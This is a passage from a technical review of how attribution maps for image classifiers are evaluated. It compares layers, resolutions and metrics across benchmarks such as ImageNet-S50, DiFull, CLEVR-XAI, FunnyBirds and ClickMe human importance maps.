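SRD at 28 by 28 does well on every score, but the ranking of the other methods depends heavily on the score and the network. Score-CAM has the best attribution localisation of the 17 sets of maps on VGG16 but the fourth worst on ResNet-50. Guided Backprop computes a pixel-level gradient while discarding negative signals. On ResNet-50, it ranks fourth on attribution localisation but thirteenth on both the pointing game and fidelity.

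Guided Backprop does well on one mask score, which is a reason to be cautious about the test. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, computed maps for the most and least likely classes of each image and found that Guided Backprop's two maps were almost identical at every layer of VGG16. Its maps therefore reveal very little about why the network chose one class over another. This hardly lowers its score on ImageNet-S50, because a map that highlights whatever object is present will usually highlight the right one. According to *Universal Organizer of SAM for Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2024), 745 of the dataset's 752 images contain only one of the labelled categories.

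Rebuffi and colleagues also report pointing accuracy on a difficult subset of PASCAL VOC, where the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On ResNet-50, with the best layer for each method, Grad-CAM scores 90.3% on all images and 82.3% on the difficult ones, compared with 82.3% and 67.9% for Guided Backprop.

LayerCAM is the most useful entry for comparing depths because it appears at two grid sizes. The 28 by 28 version has sixteen times as many cells as the 7 by 7 version, but its localisation scores are almost the same. Pointing accuracy changes by −0.004 on VGG16 and +0.007 on ResNet-50 from the coarser grid to the finer one, or about three and five images out of 752. Attribution localisation rises by 0.010 and 0.012. This score can vary more with grid size, though, since SRD's rises from .424 to .566 on VGG16 between the same two sizes.

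Gradients from the later layers also shape LayerCAM's shallow maps, so we can't conclude that the shallower layer locates objects as well as the deep one.

Small processing choices affect these scores more than the layer does. SRD subtracts the average over all classes from its class weights and drops negative values. When Kim and colleagues removed both steps from the pixel-level version, its attribution localisation fell from .561 to .490 on VGG16 and from .576 to .507 on ResNet-50. Subtracting the average but keeping the negative values gave the best pointing accuracy on ResNet-50, .958, and the worst attribution localisation, .439. Other methods could use the same two steps, and applying them to every method would show how much of SRD's lead comes from tracing vectors back to pixels.

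### Object size

Every attribution method scores well on localisation when the object fills most of the image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that even a uniform map scores 0.547 with ImageNet's object boxes, because the boxes cover more than half of the average image. On boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, it scores 0.128. Methods also differ more on small objects. Guided Backprop scored 0.710 on all ImageNet boxes and the best variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.714, but on the small boxes they scored 0.312 and 0.397.

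The ImageNet-S50 comparison doesn't include a uniform map, so it's hard to judge how good a score of 0.42 is. The uniform map's score of 0.547 against boxes can't be used as the baseline here, because outlines cover less of the image than boxes do.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues correct for size by dividing each score by the share of the image that the object covers. The small example then scores 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, and a uniform map always scores 1. However, tiny objects can dominate the average, because an object covering 1% of the image can score up to 100. Reporting results separately for each size group avoids this. *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021), which introduced the ImageNet-S masks, sorts objects into four groups, with limits at 5%, 25% and 50% of the image. Most objects in ImageNet-S are relatively small, so a breakdown by size would be informative for ImageNet-S50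 too.

These scores also all assume that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this for their two networks by covering either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, especially for small objects. This justifies the assumption on average but not for every image. A correct map of the tumour detector that relied on a printed cross would still score poorly.

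### How stretching and normalisation change the scores

Programs usually stretch a map to the size of the image before scoring it, and bilinear interpolation, the usual way to do this, blurs the edges of every cell. Suppose an object fills exactly one 32-pixel cell of a 7 by 7 grid, and the map is perfect, with 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. After stretching, a quarter of the attribution has leaked out in each dimension, so only 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 of it remains inside the object. On a 28 by 28 grid, the same object fills 4 by 4 cells and a perfect map leaks much less:

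| Width of a square object | Share of the image | Perfect 7 × 7 map | Perfect 28 × 28 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 160 pixels | 51% | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The deep layer loses 0.32 in attribution localisation on the small object, even though both maps are as good as their grids allow. Real maps are less concentrated, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but it should still favour the finer grid. LayerCAM gained only about 0.01 from that grid on ImageNet-S50, possibly because its shallower maps put more attribution on the background, which offset the benefit of sharper edges.

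The pointing game's 15-pixel margin favors coarse maps. It is almost exactly half the 32-pixel spacing of a 7 by 7 grid, so a coarse map's peak can count as a hit even if the object lies at the edge of the peak's grid cell. A 28 by 28 map has a spacing of 8 pixels and needs a smaller margin. But a single noisy pixel can be the highest point in a fine map, so the 2016 paper slightly blurred its pixel-level maps, which improved their scores a little.

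Normalisation can change a map's attribution localisation score even when the ranking of its cells stays the same. Dividing a map by its maximum, as Han and colleagues do, leaves the score unchanged, but subtracting the minimum changes it. In the 4 by 4 example, subtracting the minimum removes the faint attribution over the background and raises the score from 0.60 to 0.74. Squaring every value raises it to 0.68. Neither step changes the ranking, so the pointing game is still a miss and the IoU of the top four cells is still 3/5. Two maps should therefore go through identical processing before their attribution localisation is compared.

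### Comparing layers at matched resolution

To compare a 28 by 28 map fairly with a 7 by 7 map, one shrinks the finer map to 7 by 7 by adding up the values in each block of 4 by 4 cells. One also shrinks the mask to 7 by 7, giving each cell a value equal to the fraction of it that the object covers. If the object covers 40% of a cell, 40% of that cell's attribution counts as inside the object.

The small example shows how much this can matter. Shrinking it to 2 by 2 gives

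$$\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.07\\0.07&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Attribution localisation is still 0.60, but the highest cell now contains the object. The pointing game result therefore changes from a miss to a hit, and the IoU of the top cell is 1. The evidence has not changed, so the earlier miss was due to resolution.

Comparing the maps on the fine grid is also useful, after stretching the deep map to 28 by 28. If the shallow map does as well as the deep one on the coarse grid and better on the fine one, its extra detail is useful. If it does worse even on the coarse grid, its attribution is in the wrong region, and grainy texture isn't the only problem. Both comparisons should use the same attribution method, because at 28 by 28 on VGG16, switching from LayerCAM to SRD changes attribution localisation by 0.13, about thirteen times as much as switching LayerCAM's layer does.

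Published comparisons between layers usually enlarge every map to the size of the image but don't otherwise correct for differences in resolution. Rebuffi and colleagues did this for many layers of ResNet-50 and VGG16. Grad-CAM's pointing accuracy was lower at every earlier layer than at the last, and on ResNet-50 it was mostly below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image. Differences in grid size are unlikely to explain such a large failure, and Rebuffi and colleagues trace it to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. In GoogLeNet, the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop did slightly worse on a 7-cell grid than on finer ones, which the 2016 paper attributes mainly to the map's low resolution. Shrinking the finer maps to 7 cells would have tested that explanation directly.

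Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Eshghi and colleagues found that studies of class activation mapping measure localisation under different protocols, so they don't combine the results. They also warn that high-resolution maps only weakly tied to the class can amplify noise.

### Part masks and similar species

An outline of the whole object is the wrong standard when two classes differ only in one part. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds, and the main difference between them is the colour of their wings. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, show that Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map for both classes on a photograph of a grosbeak, because the blue body raises both scores. Their method explains the difference between the two scores instead. The weight of channel $k$ becomes

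$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $c$ is the target class, $d$ the similar class and $\gamma$ the strength of the comparison, 0.6 by default. Suppose a channel for blue bodies has a weight of 0.5 for both species, and a channel for the wings has 0.4 for the grosbeak and 0.1 for the grandala. Grad-CAM gives the body more weight, 0.5 against 0.4. After the subtraction, the body has 0.20 and the wings 0.34.

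What would a correct map score? Suppose the wings make up 15% of the visible bird, and compare a map that covers the bird evenly with one that covers only the wings:

| Map | IoU, bird mask | IoU, wing mask | Attribution localisation, bird mask | Attribution localisation, wing mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Wings only | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the bird mask, the better explanation gets a much lower IoU than the other map, and attribution localisation doesn't distinguish the two. Only scoring against the wing mask ranks the better explanation higher.

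Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP features and measured the share of attribution that fell inside a box around the whole object. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, this share rose from 0.582 to 0.629 for Grad-CAM and from 0.625 to 0.682 for LayerCAM. On cars, the gains were about 0.01 or less. A higher score means that less attribution falls outside the box, but it doesn't measure whether the attribution inside falls on a particular part, such as the wings.

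Another test by Zhang and colleagues masks the 5% of pixels with the highest attribution and measures how far the probability of the target class falls, minus the fall for the most similar class. If the target falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the similar class rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. On a set of 525 bird species, the score was 0.174 without any comparison between classes and 0.198 when the target was compared with the second most likely class. They acknowledge that this comparison directly optimises the score. When they compared the target with the fourth most likely class instead, the score was again 0.174.

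The right part also depends on which species the bird is compared with. For one photograph of a yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, which similar species share. Comparisons with three of those species each highlighted a different part (the wing, the head or the back). A single image can therefore need three part masks, and "the distinguishing part" makes sense only for a pair of classes.

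Scoring maps at this level would mean choosing pairs of similar species, marking the parts that differ, and attributing the difference between the two class scores. Attribution localisation should count only attribution on the bird, since otherwise much of a map's score comes from locating the bird. The chance score is then the part's share of the bird's area, which is 0.15 for the wings above. The pointing game needs a much smaller margin, because the usual one turns an eye 10 pixels wide into a target 40 pixels wide, with about sixteen times the area.

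Part masks also make resolution more important. For a part that covers 2% of the image, stretching alone can lower the deep map's score by a third. Shrinking both maps to 7 by 7 would remove that disadvantage but merge the part with its surroundings. For small parts, it makes more sense to compare layers on the fine grid and also score a perfect 7 by 7 map of the part, stretched in the same way. This gives the highest score the deep layer could reach.

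Even with the right mask and grid, a map that correctly shows what the classifier uses can score low, because the classifier may have learned to separate the two species by their beaks or by the kind of branch they sit on. Zhang and colleagues compared some of their maps with maps for written descriptions of the differences, such as a crest or a blue head, and the maps agreed in the examples shown. This agreement is encouraging, but a more direct test would be to change the colour of the wings and see whether the two class scores change.

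## Using constructed images where the right answer is known

A mask on a photograph records where an object is, but the network may have used something else. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite earlier findings that good image classifiers can fail to recognise a cow on a beach or label an empty green hillside "herd of sheep". When such a classifier labels real sheep correctly, some of its evidence probably comes from the grass. A correct attribution map would then highlight some grass, but the mask doesn't show how much.

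Researchers construct the images, and sometimes the network too, so that they know part of the right answer beforehand. If they cut the connections between an image region and the output, that region cannot influence the output. If they give every class the same backgrounds, the background is useless for the task. They can also remove one part of an object and record the change in the class score to measure how much that part matters.

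### Grids with disconnected cells

The grid pointing game joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and scores an attribution map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the cell containing that class, so it is attribution localisation with the cell as the mask. A uniform map scores 0.25. The test needs no outlines, and every target has the same size.

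Placing the target class in a known cell of a grid doesn't guarantee that the network used only that cell. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) gives the example of a grid with two breeds of dog. The network pools evidence for a class over the whole grid, so features of one dog can raise the score for the other breed. An attribution map that highlights both dogs may therefore be correct.

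The stricter test, DiFull, runs each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gives each cell its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. Pixels outside the target cell can't affect its score, so any attribution there is wrong. The photographs at the top left and bottom right show the same class, which catches methods that highlight everything that resembles that class, whether or not the network used it. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutions run across the borders between cells. The two versions give similar results.

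Grad-CAM fails DiFull because it applies a single weight to each channel at every position in the image. If a channel responds equally to both dogs, the map highlights both and scores about 0.5 instead of 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues exposed the same flaw in a network that couldn't use the lower part of the image.

A good DiFull score is a minimum requirement. The test doesn't measure where attribution falls within the target cell, so a map that covers the target photograph evenly, including the sky, scores 1. Methods that multiply each activation by its own gradient also pass almost automatically, because the gradient in a disconnected cell is exactly zero.

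### The same methods at three depths

Most comparisons apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and other methods at the input pixels, so they can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, applied twelve methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. They split the network at the chosen layer, treated everything before it as fixed preprocessing, and attributed the score to that layer's activations.

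The main networks were VGG19, split after the ninth of its 16 convolutions, and ResNet-152, split after stage 2. Each method produced 2,000 maps per test, from photographs the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Occlusion slides a patch over the input and records the fall in the score, and RISE does something similar with 1,000 random masks. The table summarises the results.

| Method | Grid game, input | Grid game, deeper layers | DiFull |
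|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop | near chance | only slightly better at the final layer of VGG19 | near perfect |
| Input × gradient, integrated gradients | near chance | poor in the middle, high at the final layer | near perfect |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | high | high throughout | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | below chance | poor until near the final layer, then high | poor in early layers, highlights both copies of the class at the final layer |
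| Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | below chance | better at the final layer, but still poor on about half of the grids | same problem as Grad-CAM |
| LayerCAM | weak and noisy | better at the final layer, but still poor on about half of the grids | near perfect |
| Occlusion | good on about half of the grids | improves with depth, high at the final layer | near perfect, slightly lower in later layers |
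| RISE | good on about half of the grids | little better | poor on about half of the grids |

At the final layer, four methods that work quite differently (Grad-CAM, input × gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion) locate the right cell about equally well. Two of them are known for noisy maps, evidently because they are applied at the pixels. Rao and colleagues found the same trends at every depth they tried in seven convolutional networks, so for these four methods, depth affects localization more than the choice of method does.

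Some of this agreement is unavoidable in ResNets because the class score is linear in the last stage's activations. Grad-CAM, input × gradient summed over channels, and integrated gradients starting from zero therefore all produce the same map, apart from a constant factor and the treatment of negative values. The agreement in VGG19 is more informative because its fully connected layers make the score nonlinear in those activations.

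A map at the final layer also explains less of the network, since it shows which deep features raised the score but not which pixels produced those features. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps nearer the input explain more of the network but often locate the class poorly.

### Noise and relevance at shallow layers

Rao and colleagues blurred gradient-based maps to test whether they fail at the input because the evidence is missing or because noise hides it. On VGG19, integrated gradients at the pixels, blurred with a 257-pixel-wide kernel, located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did at the final layer. With a 129-pixel kernel, the two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids, and the correlation between their scores rose from 0.30 without blurring to 0.78. On ResNet-152, it rose from 0.16 to 0.48.

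So in these cases the pixel-level map contains information about the right cell, and averaging neighbouring values cancels much of the noise. A scattered shallow map is therefore weak evidence that the shallow features don't matter for the class. But blurring loses the fine resolution that made the shallow map attractive. The blur's standard deviation is a quarter of the kernel width, or about 32 pixels for the 129-pixel kernel. That is twice the grid spacing of VGG19's last convolutional layer and equal to that of ResNet-152's. A map blurred this much can locate a photograph 224 pixels wide but not a bird's beak.

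Blurring input × gradient attributions helped on VGG19 but not on ResNets or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation, which centres activations around zero, makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random and moves their overall effect into constant terms that the method ignores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation scores high at every depth, but only when it is set to give positive contributions enough extra weight. With little or no extra weight, the maps locate the class poorly, especially at the input. With only positive contributions, the lower layers can't change the sign of the relevance they receive, so the pattern in the input map comes largely from the final layer. The high score at the input is therefore not evidence that early layers distinguish the classes, for the same reason as with FG-Grad-CAM.

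Relevance can even end up in disconnected cells. Rao and colleagues added a layer to the DiFull network with two extra units, one that sums all activations from the disconnected cells and one that computes the negative of that sum. Both feed into the next layer with a weight of 1, so they cancel and every output stays the same. Suppose the target cell contributes 2 to a unit in that next layer and the extra units contribute 10 and −10. The unit's total is still 2, but a rule that counts only positive contributions assigns 10/12 of the relevance to the disconnected cells. No ordinary network contains such a layer, but the example proves that two networks with identical outputs can get very different attribution maps.

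### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR-XAI, the test by Arras and colleagues, controls the scene without altering the network's connections. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The mask contains only the object the question is about. Because the mask changes with the question, a method that always highlights the most conspicuous object will fail here, though it could do well on ImageNet-S50.

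The test uses two scores. Mass accuracy is the same measure as attribution localisation. If the mask contains n pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the n highest-valued pixels that lie inside it. The table gives the averages for nearly 40,000 simple questions, excluding those the network got wrong. Large targets cover more than 1,000 pixels, or about 6% of the image.

| | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy, large targets | Mass accuracy, mask of all objects |
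|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Input × gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM has the lowest mass accuracy of the ten methods, although it was among the best at the final layer in the grid game. The choice of layer probably explains much of this difference, because Arras and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and the other methods in the table at the pixels. A coarse map can easily locate a quarter of an image but not a tiny sphere. On large targets, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy triples and its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55. Grad-CAM may also be poorly suited to this network, because the network compares pairs of positions after the convolutions, so the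 same channel can play different roles at different positions.

The mask is a reasonable standard here, but it excludes the object's shadow, which Arras and colleagues acknowledge the network could use to judge shape. They therefore repeated the test with only the questions about colour, which the network has to answer from the object itself. Relevance propagation scored 0.87 on these questions, close to its overall 0.85, so shadows probably had little effect on its result.

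A bigger concern is that Arras and colleagues used the masks to choose the best variant of each method, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the image with a baseline. Its mass accuracy was 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with the dataset's average colour. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a grey baseline removes nearly all attribution from a grey background, and some of the method's success therefore comes from the plain background.

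### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50 species of cartoon bird to measure how much each part of an object matters, which neither the grids nor the rendered scenes do. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possibilities. Because a program renders the birds, it can leave out a part such as the beak and show what is behind it.

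Deleting part of a photograph usually creates an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by removing random parts from half of the training images. They train the network to treat every species that fits the remaining parts as correct.

They measure a part's importance as the fall in the class score when it is missing, and the attribution method's estimate as the total attribution on that part. The correctness score is based on the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two across the five parts:

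$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\rho}$$

A score of 0.5 means no correlation. Contrastivity tests whether the map changes with the class. It takes two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checks whether the map for each species gives more weight to the parts that species shares with the bird.

| | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Contrastivity, VGG16 | Contrastivity, ResNet-50 |
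|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The average rank correlation between Grad-CAM's ordering of parts by importance and the measured ordering is 0.5 on VGG16 but only 0.1 on ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 map usually gives higher scores to the right parts for a class. Correctness was a weakness of all the methods tested, so a map that highlights the beak more than the tail is poor evidence that the beak mattered more.

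Measuring importance by removing one part at a time assumes that the network processes each part separately, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the hooked beak and the striped tail are each enough to identify a species. Removing either one barely changes the score, so both appear unimportant, although removing both would make the species unrecognisable. This could happen often, since only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations exist and a few parts may be enough to tell them apart. The completeness score partly accounts for this by accepting any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

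### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues use constructed images to test the scores themselves, including several that need no mask. Their dataset has six classes (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) pasted onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary at random in colour, rotation, size and position, and some are very small. All classes share the same range of backgrounds, and the test scenes differ from the training scenes. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, so they must be using the shapes.

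The mask of the shape serves as the ground truth $G$, and the quality of a map $L$ is its cosine similarity to that mask:

$$\frac{L\cdot G}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$$

Domeniconi and colleagues then check which of the scores used on ordinary photographs agree best with this similarity.

### Scores that need no mask

Average Drop ($\mathrm{AD}$ in the formula below) is the mean relative fall in the class probability after masking, and it has several versions. The usual version multiplies every pixel by its value in the map, while the Relevance-CAM experiments kept the highest-scoring half of the pixels. Both divide the fall by the probability for the original image. Domeniconi and colleagues print a formula that divides by the probability for the masked image, presumably by mistake, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would then count as 3 instead of 0.75.

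An attribution map can get a low Average Drop by keeping the whole image. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a map that is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel. With ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this map's Average Drop was 0.4%, compared with 33.0% for Grad-CAM and 8.6% for Score-CAM.

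To penalise such maps, they combined three quantities into one score, ADCC. Complexity, $\mathrm{Cmx}$, is the average value of the map. Coherency, $\mathrm{Coh}$, is the correlation between the map and a second map computed from the masked image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. ADCC is a harmonic mean, which is low if any one component is low:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Coh}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{Cmx}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}}$$

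The map of ones has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero. But a map that is 0.5 almost everywhere gets round the penalty. Domeniconi and colleagues set one pixel to 0 and another to 1, so that rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 changes nothing. Masking with this map only halves the pixel values, and a network can usually still recognise the object. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If the drop is 10%, then

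$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9} \approx 0.73$$

Poppi and colleagues report scores on ResNet-50 of 0.75 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 for Grad-CAM++. A map that contains no information about the image therefore scores almost as well as two standard methods. The complexity term does little to separate them, because Grad-CAM++ has an average complexity of 0.44 on that network, not far below 0.5. Domeniconi and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks that this map gets Average Drop and ADCC values comparable to those of real methods.

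Both scores were still in use in 2025. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps, uses both scores to evaluate Grad-CAM maps. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) relies mainly on ADCC and two measures of confidence, but acknowledges that such scores may not fully capture the quality of an explanation.

### Removing pixels in order

ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses the map only to rank the pixels. It removes the most relevant 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, then repeats this with the least relevant. It fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which leaves fewer artefacts than a black patch. The score is the average difference in class probability between the two orders. If the probability is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 after removing the least relevant pixels and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after removing the most relevant, the score is (0.5 +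 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4, or about 0.53.

The half-grey map fails this test because nearly all its pixels are tied. Either order removes an arbitrary set of pixels, so the average difference should be close to zero.

But any change to a map that preserves the order of its pixels also leaves its ROAD score unchanged. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, show the same weakness in other removal tests, where adding a constant to every pixel of the map doesn't change the score. Their alternative subtracts a penalty when the share of attribution used so far differs from the share of the class score recovered. In their main example, the penalty moves a Guided Backprop map of a warplane ahead of a noisier map. They consider this the right result, but a map with a sharp outline isn't necessarily faithful, and Guided Backprop's maps barely change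 with the class being explained.

ARCC, the score that Domeniconi and colleagues used for RefineCAM, replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with ROAD:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Coh}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{Cmx}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}}$$

With a ROAD of 0.02, the half-grey map's ARCC falls to about 0.06. But the formula needs a lower limit on ROAD, because ROAD is negative when a map ranks the pixels backwards. If ROAD were −0.4 and the other two terms stayed the same, ARCC would be 6, above its intended maximum of 1.

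### Agreement with the ground truth

Domeniconi and colleagues computed these scores for ten attribution methods on four networks, including a vision transformer. They correlated each score with cosine similarity on the shapes and with the overall FunnyBirds score on the birds.

| | Shapes | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|
| ARCC | highest correlation | about level with ROAD |
| ROAD | below ARCC | about level with ARCC |
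| Average Drop | lowest correlation | lowest correlation |

The Average Drop result is the most useful because it was the same on two quite different datasets and has a clear explanation. It weakens the earlier comparisons between layers that relied on Average Drop, although large gaps, such as the one between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM at stage 2 of ResNet-50, are harder to dismiss. Those experiments kept a fixed half of the pixels, so a method couldn't score better by highlighting everything.

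ARCC's lead on the shapes may come partly from how the test measures quality. Suppose a shape covers 2% of the image and a map has the value 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere. Raising the background to 0.2 lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.58 but doesn't change the order of the pixels, so ROAD's score stays the same while ARCC's changes through its complexity term. Penalising the higher background values is fair here because the background carries no information about the class. In a photograph where the network uses the background, the same preference for compact maps could favour the wrong explanation.

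Domeniconi and colleagues computed all five CAM methods at the end of the shallowest stage, so their results support using ARCC to compare methods at that stage, but not to compare a shallow map with a deep one. A deep map's complexity and coherency may differ simply because its grid is coarser.

### How far the results transfer

Comparing an attribution map with the shape mask assumes that the network relies on the whole shape, but a few corners may be enough to recognise a triangle. A correct map covering only the 10% of the shape that the network used would have a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the mask, while a blob covering the whole shape and an equally large area of background would score 0.71. Counting all attribution to the background as an error is also too strict, because the network has to use the inside of a square to tell whether it is empty or filled, and the inside of an empty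 square is background.

Constructed scenes are also much simpler than photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues want to add more kinds of object, richer backgrounds and occlusion. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but kept the simpler version because the networks learned to ignore the additions and the scores hardly changed. This shows that the result is stable within this task, where the extra detail was irrelevant, but in natural photographs texture and background often help to identify the class. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well. Their rankings of methods also change between VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

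The grid tests use real photographs, so their results about depth are more likely to apply to other natural images, but each target is an entire photograph. Researchers could use FunnyBirds to extend the comparison to parts. They would apply the same attribution method at all four stages of a ResNet-50, add up the attribution on each part, and compare the totals with the measured importances. If the shallow maps ranked the parts as well as the deep maps did, their finer resolution would be an advantage.

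## Comparing maps with human judgement

Unlike tests that use object masks or constructed images, some tests involve the people who have to read the maps. Researchers have asked people to mark the important regions of a photograph, to say which of several maps they prefer, or to predict a network's output after studying its maps. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In the X-ray example, a radiologist would prefer a map that highlights the tumour, but that map doesn't help anyone predict the output of the network, which relies on the printed cross.

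### Collecting and scoring human importance maps

The largest collection of human importance maps covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs and comes from an online game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas, from which the player's partner, the network VGG16, has to recognise the object as quickly as possible. Each pixel's importance is the probability that a player marked it.

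Players mostly mark the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the spade of a shovel. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), this preference for the "front" or "face" of an object distinguishes the maps from object outlines.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe to score 84 networks. For each image, they computed the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the human map and the network's map. Since people also disagree with each other, they split the players at random into two groups, correlated the groups' average maps, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean correlation was 0.66, and they divided the network's score by it:

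$$\text{human alignment} = \frac{\rho_{\text{network, people}}}{0.66}$$

A correlation of 0.25 therefore counts as 38% alignment. The correction somewhat overstates alignment, because an average over all players is less noisy than an average over half of them. By the standard formulas, a network that matched the underlying human map perfectly would correlate with the average over all players at about 0.89, and so score about 135%.

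### Accuracy and human alignment

In 2022, DenseNet121, a convolutional network, aligned best with people among the 84 networks, at 38%. More accurate networks agreed less with people. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its alignment was 22%, the same as BagNet33's, which was 63% accurate.

Even 38% is less impressive than it sounds. People tend to mark the centre of a photograph, so Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all ClickMe maps against each individual map. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map, which is the same for every image.

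The trend also appears with Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game in which both players are human, although Clicktionary covers only 200 images. This is some evidence that the trend doesn't come from using VGG16 as the partner, which could favour older networks if players learn what VGG16 responds to.

Noise could also explain the trend, because the network maps were plain gradients at the pixels. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that the trend remains after shrinking the maps by a factor of 16, so fine-grained noise is probably not the main cause. Differences between architectures are harder to rule out, since the gradients of vision transformers often have a blocky pattern that those of convolutional networks lack.

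Later results put a different network first but confirmed the decline. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variance. Alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which they attribute to the networks' reliance on features that people don't use, such as background textures and printed labels. Their maps were smoothed gradients, so the result can't be compared directly with the 38%.

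In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one convolutional network, varying how much the training rewarded classifying images and how much it rewarded modelling what images look like. ClickMe alignment was highest with a weight of 0.3 on modelling images and lower at both extremes. So two networks with the same layers and training images can differ in human alignment because of their training goals.

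Networks can also be trained directly to agree with human judgement. The neural harmonizer, developed by Fel and colleagues, penalizes differences between the network's gradient map and the ClickMe map at several levels of blur. It raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. The gain in alignment is unsurprising because the training used ClickMe maps of other images.

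A separate experiment is more informative because the harmonizer didn't train the network for it. The experiment gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary one's. This suggests that the training changed how the network uses the features as well as how its gradients look.

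*Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) modified training images according to where people had looked, but this didn't bring the networks' Grad-CAM maps closer to human gaze overall, so indirect training of this kind may not be enough.

### Explanation alignment

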